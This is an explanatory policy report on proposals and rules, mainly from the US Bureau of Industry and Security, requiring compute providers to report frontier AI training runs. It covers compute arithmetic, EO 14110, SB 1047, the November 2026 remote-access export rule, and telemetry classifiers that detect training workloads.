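# Early government visibility into frontier AI training through compute-provider reporting

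## Training runs, compute providers and the case for early notice

Compute-provider reporting is a proposed way for governments to learn, before a very capable AI model is released, that a company is training it. Companies that rent out computing hardware would notify a government when a customer carries out an exceptionally large training run. A training run is one continuous use of a group of networked chips to train a model, from the start to the final saved version. The idea took shape in the United States in 2023 from concerns that foreign militaries could rent chips that American law kept them from buying, and that officials kept learning about powerful new models only when everyone else did.

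The proposal depends on a physical fact. Training a model at the frontier, the largest scale of its time, takes so much calculation that a developer has to link together tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), and those chips often belong to somebody else. Researchers call the calculation "compute" and count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The confusingly similar FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of networked chips performs each second. Suppose that a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

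$$10^{5} \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

These are round numbers for illustration, but any provider can do the multiplication. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers bill by the chip-hour. Chip-hours can be converted into total operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The cluster in the example would cross that threshold after about 29 days.

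### From chip order to release

Training a frontier model starts with ordering hardware. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that accelerators were so scarce that customers had to request them in advance, and that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually involved negotiating with a provider's sales team. Developers also want their chips in one tightly connected cluster, because training needs fast links between chips, so scattered spare capacity is much less useful to them. Many contracts state the total amount of compute at signing, while other customers add to their orders over time. If no suitable cluster is available, someone has to build one and secure the land, power and cooling for it.

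In the next stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the model gradually learns general patterns from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

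In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on narrower data, or applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, and alternates this with testing until the model performs to specification. The *International AI Safety Report* rates post-training as only moderately compute-intensive, though it also finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation at the time of use. A training run is one continuous use of a cluster, so a single model can take several runs, perhaps on different clusters and months apart. Developers also use compute on trial runs and false starts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute as the actual training, so a customer's total bill overstates the size of its largest run.

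The developer's own staff then start using the model, often before it is finished. This is usually called *internal deployment*, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as the use of AI systems within the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the few public statements on the practice. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Outsiders know especially little about this stage, so by the time a government first hears of a model on its release date, the model may have been writing code and helping to build its own successor for some time.

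Release is the last step. The developer either offers access over the internet while keeping the model's weights (the numbers set by training) private, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the leading open models come to roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett is arguing for the ability to halt AI development, a much bigger ambition than knowing about it, but the difference in hardware matters for knowledge too, because a copy of a finished model is much easier to hide than the cluster that trained it.

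Not every giant cluster is used for training. Serving a popular model to millions of users also takes enormous amounts of hardware, and in early 2024 most AI compute worldwide went to serving models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

### Renting a cluster and owning one

A compute provider is a company that supplies accelerators to others as a service. The largest are the big cloud companies, or "hyperscalers". Others are specialist clouds that deal mainly in AI hardware, and resellers that rent capacity and resell it. Sastry and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market outside China. Meta, Google and Amazon were big enough to own the chips they used, while most other developers rented. Most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of a hyperscaler or partnered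 with one, as OpenAI was with Microsoft and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google. These findings describe early 2024, and the balance between owned and rented chips may have changed considerably since.

Whether a developer rents or owns its cluster matters to a government seeking information because it determines who holds the records. A company that rents out a cluster knows the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, how they are connected and how many hours they run. It generally doesn't know what code the customer is running or on what data, and its contracts usually forbid it to look. The developer knows all of this but has its own reasons not to disclose it. When a developer uses an in-house cluster, no outside company has comparable records.

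Proponents of compute-provider reporting have also wanted it to cover in-house clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explicitly includes them so that a technology company cannot escape a rule by classing its training as internal use. Egan and Heim more tentatively suggested that it could be desirable for such companies to monitor and record their own use, and expected that the US government would need new legal authority to require it. But if Meta's data-center division reported a model that Meta was training, the developer would be reporting on itself, and the notice would lack the independence that makes a cloud company's records useful.

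### What early visibility is

Early visibility here means a government's knowledge of who is training a frontier model, at what scale and since when, before the model is released. It is narrower than "visibility" in the wider literature. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) uses that word to mean understanding which actors develop, deploy and use compute-intensive AI, and how. Early visibility leaves out most of the "how". A government with perfect early visibility would know that a certain company had been running a cluster of a certain size since March, but not whether the model in training could help someone design a pathogen.

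Early notice is distinct from two other roles proposed for compute providers, enforcement and tracing misuse. Enforcement means making a provider act against a customer, for instance by cutting off a developer that has broken a rule. Tracing misuse means identifying the person or company responsible for a harm that has already happened. Either might use the same records as early notice, but a government can receive notices of training runs without having the power to stop them or an incident to investigate.

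### Where the idea came from

The general idea predates the current generation of models. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no systematic measurements of it. They wanted officials to track, among much else, which actors controlled the talent, data and computing resources that go into AI, and they listed early warning among the benefits. But they proposed that governments measure AI from the outside, by analysing what was commercially available, and explicitly said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. Requiring cloud companies to report on named customers would give governments a kind of access that this proposal did not seek.

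In September 2023, the news site Semafor reported that the White House was considering a rule requiring cloud companies to disclose when a customer bought computing resources above some threshold. The rule would be modeled on banking, where firms must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It was meant to identify threats, particularly foreign ones, ahead of time. If a company in the Middle East began building a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud, American authorities would in theory get early warning.

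Microsoft, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, all supported some version of compute-provider reporting. Critics warned of a surveillance programme, and Semafor's reporter argued that falling compute requirements could make any threshold out of date by the time officials agreed on it. She also saw a conflict of interest, because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would be reporting to the government on start-ups that rented its chips to compete with OpenAI.

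Egan and Heim set out the first detailed design for the idea the following month. They called it "know your customer" (KYC), a banking term for the duty to verify who a client is and who owns or controls it. They wanted to address a gap in US export controls. Chinese entities could not buy the most advanced American chips but could use them through the cloud, and no American provider had a duty to check who its customers were. Under the proposed scheme, providers would verify the identity of any customer whose compute passed a threshold and keep records. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute level of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so that it would cover only a handful of models.

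Under the scheme, providers would have reported only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on a sanctions list or with strong links to a country of concern. One suggested risk factor was a request for far more compute than cutting-edge models normally needed, which could have given early warning of a leap in scale. If an American start-up with transparent owners had ordered the usual amount of compute for a frontier model, the provider would have recorded the order but not reported it.

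In March 2024, Heim, Fist and colleagues separated four roles that a compute provider could play. As a securer it protects models from theft, as a record keeper it collects and retains basic facts about customers and their usage, as a verifier it actively checks what customers claim, and as an enforcer it restricts access. Early visibility draws on record keeping, the least intrusive role after security, since providers already keep much of the information for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues thought the information should often stay with the provider until someone requests it under a warrant or another existing legal power, but that regulators might reasonably require providers to report some things unasked, such as a large training run. They wanted to involve providers because governments depended heavily on what AI companies chose to tell them, and those companies had growing incentives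 to obscure their results.

### The argument in seven premises

Put together, these proposals imply an argument for making providers report frontier runs to a government. None of the papers sets it out as a single chain, but it needs all of the following to hold:

1. The models that matter most to governments come from training runs that compute can pick out.
2. Compute providers can recognise such runs among everything else that their customers do.
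3. Reports reach the government well before the model's release.
4. Few frontier runs escape the duty to report.
5. No other source supplies the same facts.
6. Government agencies can put the knowledge to use.
7. Governments can keep the reports safe.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. If providers can't recognise a training run, they have nothing to report. If a third of frontier runs go unreported, a government still learns about the rest, but it shouldn't assume those are the only ones. If developers already report the same facts reliably, provider reports are accurate but mostly redundant. If the reports leak, the policy could leave a government worse off than if it had never received them.

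The case for compute reporting starts with general-purpose models. Egan and Heim conceded that some smaller, specialised models raise concerns about biochemical weapons or cyberattacks and would fall below any sensible threshold. The list of runs to track would be short, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Proponents expect to recognise these runs from existing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the claim that providers' current data infrastructure covers the core indicators, but this leaves open how reliably anyone can distinguish training from other heavy use.

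How early a government gets notice depends on when the report is due. A report due when the customer signs the contract comes before pre-training, post-training and internal use. One due when the customer's compute crosses a threshold comes partway through these stages, after about 29 days in the example above, and later if the cluster is slower or the threshold is higher. Reporting can miss runs that no outside provider hosts, runs on foreign providers beyond the government's reach, and runs that customers split between several companies.

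Compute providers hold records of actual use that are tied to a named customer and separate from the developer's own, so agencies would not have to rely entirely on trusting developers. Developers can still describe their runs in far more detail, and satellite images or power permits may reveal a large site before anyone trains on it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield expected provider reports to speed up the regulatory response to sudden advances. Egan and Heim also had more everyday uses in mind, such as showing officials which companies to talk to and letting the government check whether developers were keeping their voluntary safety commitments.

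Even supporters of reporting worried about confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues point out that advance knowledge of a rival's new pre-training run is valuable business information. Reporting would put this information about several competitors in one government office. Sastry and colleagues thought that this would make the regulator a uniquely attractive target for commercial and foreign espionage, and that staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could do damage even without a break-in.

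## Reporting rules proposed and adopted so far

The United States has never had a general requirement for cloud companies to report their customers' frontier training runs. The closest it came was a January 2024 proposal that would have required them to report foreign customers only. American developers were to report on themselves under a different law. Of the measures in the table, only a January 2024 survey of developers and a November 2026 export rule have ever been binding on a company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls and industrial surveys, handles all the federal measures.

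| Measure | Who reports, and about what | Trigger | Deadline | Legal authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers on their models; cluster owners on their clusters; US cloud companies on foreign customers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a model; 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster | Left to the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act; emergency economic powers for the cloud duty | Revocation, January 2025 |
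| BIS survey, January 2024 | Developers already known to BIS, on themselves | Receipt of the survey | One-off | Defense Production Act | Confidential answers |
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies, on foreign customers | A transaction that could lead to the training of a large model | 15 days, or 30 through a foreign reseller | Emergency economic powers | No known final rule |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Cluster operators, on any customer | Use of enough compute to train a model under the bill | On the attorney general's request | State law | Veto, September 2024 |
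| Developer proposal, September 2024 | US developers and cluster owners, on themselves | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Quarterly | Defense Production Act | No known final rule |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centers, on customers linked to China and other embargoed countries | Access to more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance | Licence before the export or service | Export Control Reform Act | In force |

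### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require three kinds of reports. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" would report on their training activities, their protection of the model's weights and their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power. American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

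Under the definition quoted in the Federal Register (2024), a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Nobody can apply that test before a model exists, so the order also set interim thresholds. The reporting duty for developers began at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting duty for clusters covered machines in a single data center that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster threshold meant roughly 100,000 H100s, or about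 half as many at 8-bit precision, which the order didn't exclude.

The order treated American and foreign customers differently partly because its duties rested on different laws. The duties on developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The duties on cloud companies relied on the president's emergency powers over economic dealings with foreigners. Those powers could cover a foreign developer using Amazon's cloud but not an American start-up doing the same. Amazon would have had to report that a very large cluster existed, and the start-up would have had to report what it was training there, but no one independent of the start-up would have connected the two.

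### The survey of January 2024

BIS started with developers, issuing a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any company reported a training run that officials didn't already know about.

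The survey was also limited because BIS could send it only to companies it knew of. The developer most likely to surprise a government is one that officials haven't noticed, and a cloud company's customer records would help most in identifying that kind of developer.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Three days after the survey, BIS published a proposed rule for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Most of the rule carried out an order that President Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, to make it harder for foreign hackers to operate from rented American servers, and had little to do with AI. BIS proposed that US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing hardware) verify the identity of their foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial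 Intelligence* notes that the duties extended to the providers' foreign resellers. The rule would also have let the commerce secretary impose "special measures", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* describes as prohibitions or conditions on particular customers or foreign jurisdictions.

In addition to this scheme, a provider would have had to notify Commerce of any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. It would have had 15 calendar days from the transaction, or from learning of it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to tell the American provider, which would then have had to report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. BIS left the technical definition of a large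 model to a later notice. The executive order's default was 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

Because of the words "could result", a contract for a big enough cluster might have triggered a report about two weeks after signing, possibly before pre-training had begun. No other American proposal would have required such early reports from a source independent of the developer. But the proposal would have produced no reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then training some of the largest models on rented clusters, because they are American companies.

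Industry commenters objected mainly to the cybersecurity part. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that multiple deficiencies would make the proposed measures ineffective. That argument is plausible for ordinary hacking, since someone who needs one server for a week can give a false name or rent it in another country. It is much less persuasive for frontier training, because a customer would find it hard to negotiate for tens of thousands of linked accelerators under an alias.

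A duty to identify foreign cloud customers raises a civil-liberties problem. A provider can't tell who is foreign without checking, so the duty can easily become one to ask every customer for identification, including an American who rents a small server to host a website. Critics had already warned of a surveillance programme when Semafor reported on the idea in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in part by revising its plans before publication. It said the proposal incorporated many of the comments on a September 2021 notice, and it asked for views on minimum standards for verification, access and record-keeping.

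Providers can report frontier training runs without checking the identities of all their customers. A reporting duty that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would affect only a few customers, whose names the provider already knows from negotiating with them. BIS proposed the reporting duty and the identity checks together because both fell under the same emergency powers, and this exposed the AI reports to objections that were mostly about the identity checks.

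### Developers and cluster owners

In September 2024 BIS proposed making the survey a permanent requirement. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, covered companies developing dual-use foundation models and anyone with a large enough computing cluster. These "covered U.S. persons" (the proposal's term, also used in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*) would have had to report to BIS every quarter on their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months.

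The proposed text kept the order's main thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. Reports would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions about topics such as security and safety testing. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer them and 7 days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

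Under this calendar, the amount of warning depended on how far ahead a developer planned. If a company decided in March to start a run on May 1, BIS would have learned of it by April 15, before the run began. If the company decided on April 20 instead, the run would have first appeared in the report due on July 15, when it was 75 days old. The 100-day run in the earlier example would have been three-quarters finished by then. A developer could also change its plans or describe them vaguely, and BIS would have had no outside record to check them against.

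Critics of the order thought the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, was a poor basis for supervising AI development. BIS addressed this when explaining the proposal. The Act expressly allows the government to obtain information for studies of whether industry can support national defense. BIS pointed out that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so it argued that the government needs to know how many companies are building or planning such models, how safely the models behave and how well the companies protect them.

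This reply works well for the facts that matter to early visibility, because the number of companies training very large models and the location of the biggest clusters are ordinary subjects for an industrial survey. A permanent programme of safety questions is harder to describe as an industry study, and no court settled the point before the order was revoked. BIS had a more definite answer on commercial secrecy, since the Act's confidentiality provisions would have protected everything that companies submitted.

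### Cluster operators in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill mainly about the duties of AI developers, also included rules for anyone operating a cluster with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to identify the customer, record its payment method and business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to confirm the details and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing. The bill initially covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train.

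These duties would have covered both American and foreign customers, filling the gap that BIS left. However, operators would have kept the records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general only on request. The attorney general would have needed some reason to ask, so records of a run that nobody suspected would have stayed in the operator's files. The bill also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources promptly, which would have helped with enforcement but not with early notice.

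Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of the risk of their actual use. This objection was not specific to the cluster section. A year later, California passed a narrower law on frontier developers that left out the duties of cluster operators.

### The revocation and the two unfinished proposals

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

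The revocation removed the instruction behind BIS's developer proposal, though the Defense Production Act still allows the government to survey industry, and BIS could in principle send another questionnaire. The revocation also removed the basis for the AI reports in BIS's cloud proposal, but not for the identity checks, which rested on Trump's own order of January 2021.

Neither proposal appears to have become law. In February 2026, the independent website FR Tracker, which follows federal rulemaking, showed no final rule matched to the cloud proposal on its page *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). That month, its page *Docket No. 240905-0231* listed the developer proposal as the only document in the docket, with neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal. As of December 2026, both proposals are best described as formally pending but inactive, though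 this evidence is ten months old and either could have been withdrawn since. Agencies usually answer public comments when they issue a final rule, and BIS hadn't issued one for either proposal, so most of the 2024 objections had no official reply.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rented computing power again in November 2026, this time through export controls. Chinese companies could apparently still rent advanced chips abroad that they couldn't buy. As demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in neighboring countries where companies were building data centers to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had already used individual licences against the practice. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip sales to China if the buyer screened its own customers to prevent unauthorised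 remote access.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 required agencies to change the term. The chips and models are the same as before, and the new name doesn't indicate a higher level of ability.

Under the rule, a company needs a BIS licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). The customers in question are those with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions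 of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16-bit precision this gives

$$989.5 \times 16 \approx 15{,}832, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\ \text{chips}.$$

By the National Law Review's count, the limit for Nvidia's newer B200 is 334 chips, or five of the company's 72-chip racks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) adds that BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites.

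This is a tiny cluster by frontier standards. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 units correspond to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. If each of the 758 chips sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, they would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The licence requirement will therefore apply to a lot of ordinary activity, such as serving a chatbot to customers or training a modest model, as well as to any frontier run.

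### What BIS learns from the new rule

The rule makes chip exporters collect information about their customers' customers. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter has to obtain details of the foreign data center's identity checks, including whether companies or persons in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. BIS expects exporters to keep these records, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Exporters and foreign data centers that want American chips therefore both have a strong reason to make sure the information is provided.

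The duty continues after delivery, so a data center that installs its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies in the embargoed countries, even if another company is renting the chips.

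The licence requirement could give American officials very early notice of a Chinese developer's plans for a large run in Malaysia. The licence has to come before the export, or before the data center starts providing access above the threshold, so an honest application would reach BIS before training began. BIS would learn who the customer was and roughly how much computing power it wanted. A developer that expected a refusal might rent non-American chips or find a data center willing to conceal its identity, and BIS would then receive no application.

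BIS gets no comparable information about most other frontier runs. If an American, British or Emirati developer rents the same Malaysian data center, the new control doesn't apply unless the developer is working for a company in an embargoed country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the control also doesn't cover computing power rented from facilities inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. A Chinese company that rented a cluster in Texas would fall outside it, although the cloud proposal of January 2024 would have covered that case. The customer records mostly stay in exporters' files until BIS asks for them or a company applies for a licence.

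The rule does create one regular stream of reports, on chip shipments. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on its shipments, including the parties to the sale, the destination and the number and power of the chips. Officials could use these reports to see where American companies are building capacity in the five countries, but not to tell whether anyone had started a training run.

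The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of it. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS maintains that an existing control already applied to exports of advanced chips when a restricted company was the data center's main remote user, with more than half of its total compute. It has invited companies that broke that control to disclose this voluntarily, which may bring in information about past arrangements.

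The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have until February 17, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

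## What a compute provider can observe about a customer's run

A reporting rule such as BIS's January 2024 cloud proposal works only if a provider can recognise a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. The provider can estimate how much computation a customer has done from little more than an invoice. It is harder to tell whether that computation was training, although researchers made considerable progress on this in 2025 and 2026.

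### Records that providers already keep

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. They found that providers keep records to bill customers, maintain their machines and catch fraud.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
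|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

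Billing records are the provider's most dependable evidence because a customer can't use 50,000 chips while the provider counts only 500. The provider also knows where the cluster is and can work out from the network layout which machines could work on the same job. It measures how much data enters and leaves the cluster, and unusual volumes could mean that machines elsewhere are taking part in the run.

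Customers can falsify names and addresses. But so few rent at frontier scale that Heim and colleagues think providers could use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns the company.

### From chip-hours to operations

To estimate a customer's compute, a provider multiplies four numbers:

$$C = N \times P \times U \times T$$

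Here *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *P* each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *U* the utilisation and *T* the time in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100-class chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the sustained speed in the earlier 100,000-chip example amounts to 40% utilisation. If a developer rents that cluster, it performs

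$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

The hypothetical cluster passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 29 days and reaches about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> after 90. In billing terms, 10<sup>26</sup> operations correspond to about 69 million chip-hours, whatever the size of the cluster. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 16,384 H100s running for 54 days for Meta's Llama 3 405B. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of what the hypothetical cluster does in 90 days.

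The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own records, but it has to assume the utilisation and number format. The format matters because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the invoice is the same either way. The table applies the formula to the 100,000-chip cluster under several assumptions, and none of the utilisation figures is a measurement.

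| Format and assumed utilisation | Days to 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 39 | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 16-bit, 40% | 29 | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 16-bit, 50% | 23 | 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8-bit, 30% | 19 | 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8-bit, 40% | 14 | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The provider could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three about the total, and by more than three weeks about the date the customer crossed 10<sup>26</sup>. These errors are a serious problem for a rule that depends on the exact day, but they matter much less for judging whether a customer is anywhere near the frontier, since every row in the table describes a very large run.

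Even published examples can be imprecise. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days and reach 10<sup>26</sup> after about 57.

A provider can also use the formula to rule out customers without knowing anything about their work. Even at 100% utilisation and in 8-bit format, a customer would need about 6,400 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so the provider can ignore any customer that rents fewer during that period.

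For the few customers that remain, the provider can replace some assumptions with measurements. Heim and colleagues suggest reading the counters on each chip that record executed instructions, or measuring the flow of data to and from its memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to performance, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. All these methods give an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, because the provider can't know that every operation went into the same model.

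### Telling training from other work

A customer with 100,000 chips might be serving a chatbot rather than training a model. Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model that each chip calculates from its share of the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inference, the use of a finished model, doesn't need this exchange across all the chips, because separate batches of requests are independent. Heim and colleagues therefore expected a frontier training run to stand out by its use of tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of traffic between machines and limited contact with the internet.

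They proposed a procedure for using these differences. A provider would first list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. It would run or simulate known workloads on each one and record the power draw, traffic and chip activity. It would use these recordings to set numerical cut-offs or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. When a customer asked for one of the listed configurations, the provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what the cluster was for and run the classifier to check the answer. Staff would follow up if the result was unclear.

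In 2024 the evidence that compute providers could classify workloads was promising but limited. Researchers had trained classifiers on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster and reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

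Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a broader test using nine built-in GPU readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which a provider can collect without slowing the chip down or seeing any customer data. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30-second stretches of readings. It missed about 1% of the training and mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training.

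A 3% false-alarm rate would be far too high for screening every customer, but it is tolerable if the provider has already used billing records to narrow the list to a handful. The provider can then ask any customer the classifier flags about the workload. It can also watch for weeks instead of 30 seconds, although the classifier may mislabel an unusual workload the same way each time.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds designing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. The disguises that were hardest to detect exploited knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, and it caught only 43–87% of them when it hadn't been trained on that type. On machines with several GPUs training together, it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, because the traffic between chips is hard to hide. That is encouraging for frontier runs, but the largest machine in the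 test had eight GPUs, and the hypothetical cluster would contain 12,500 machines of that size.

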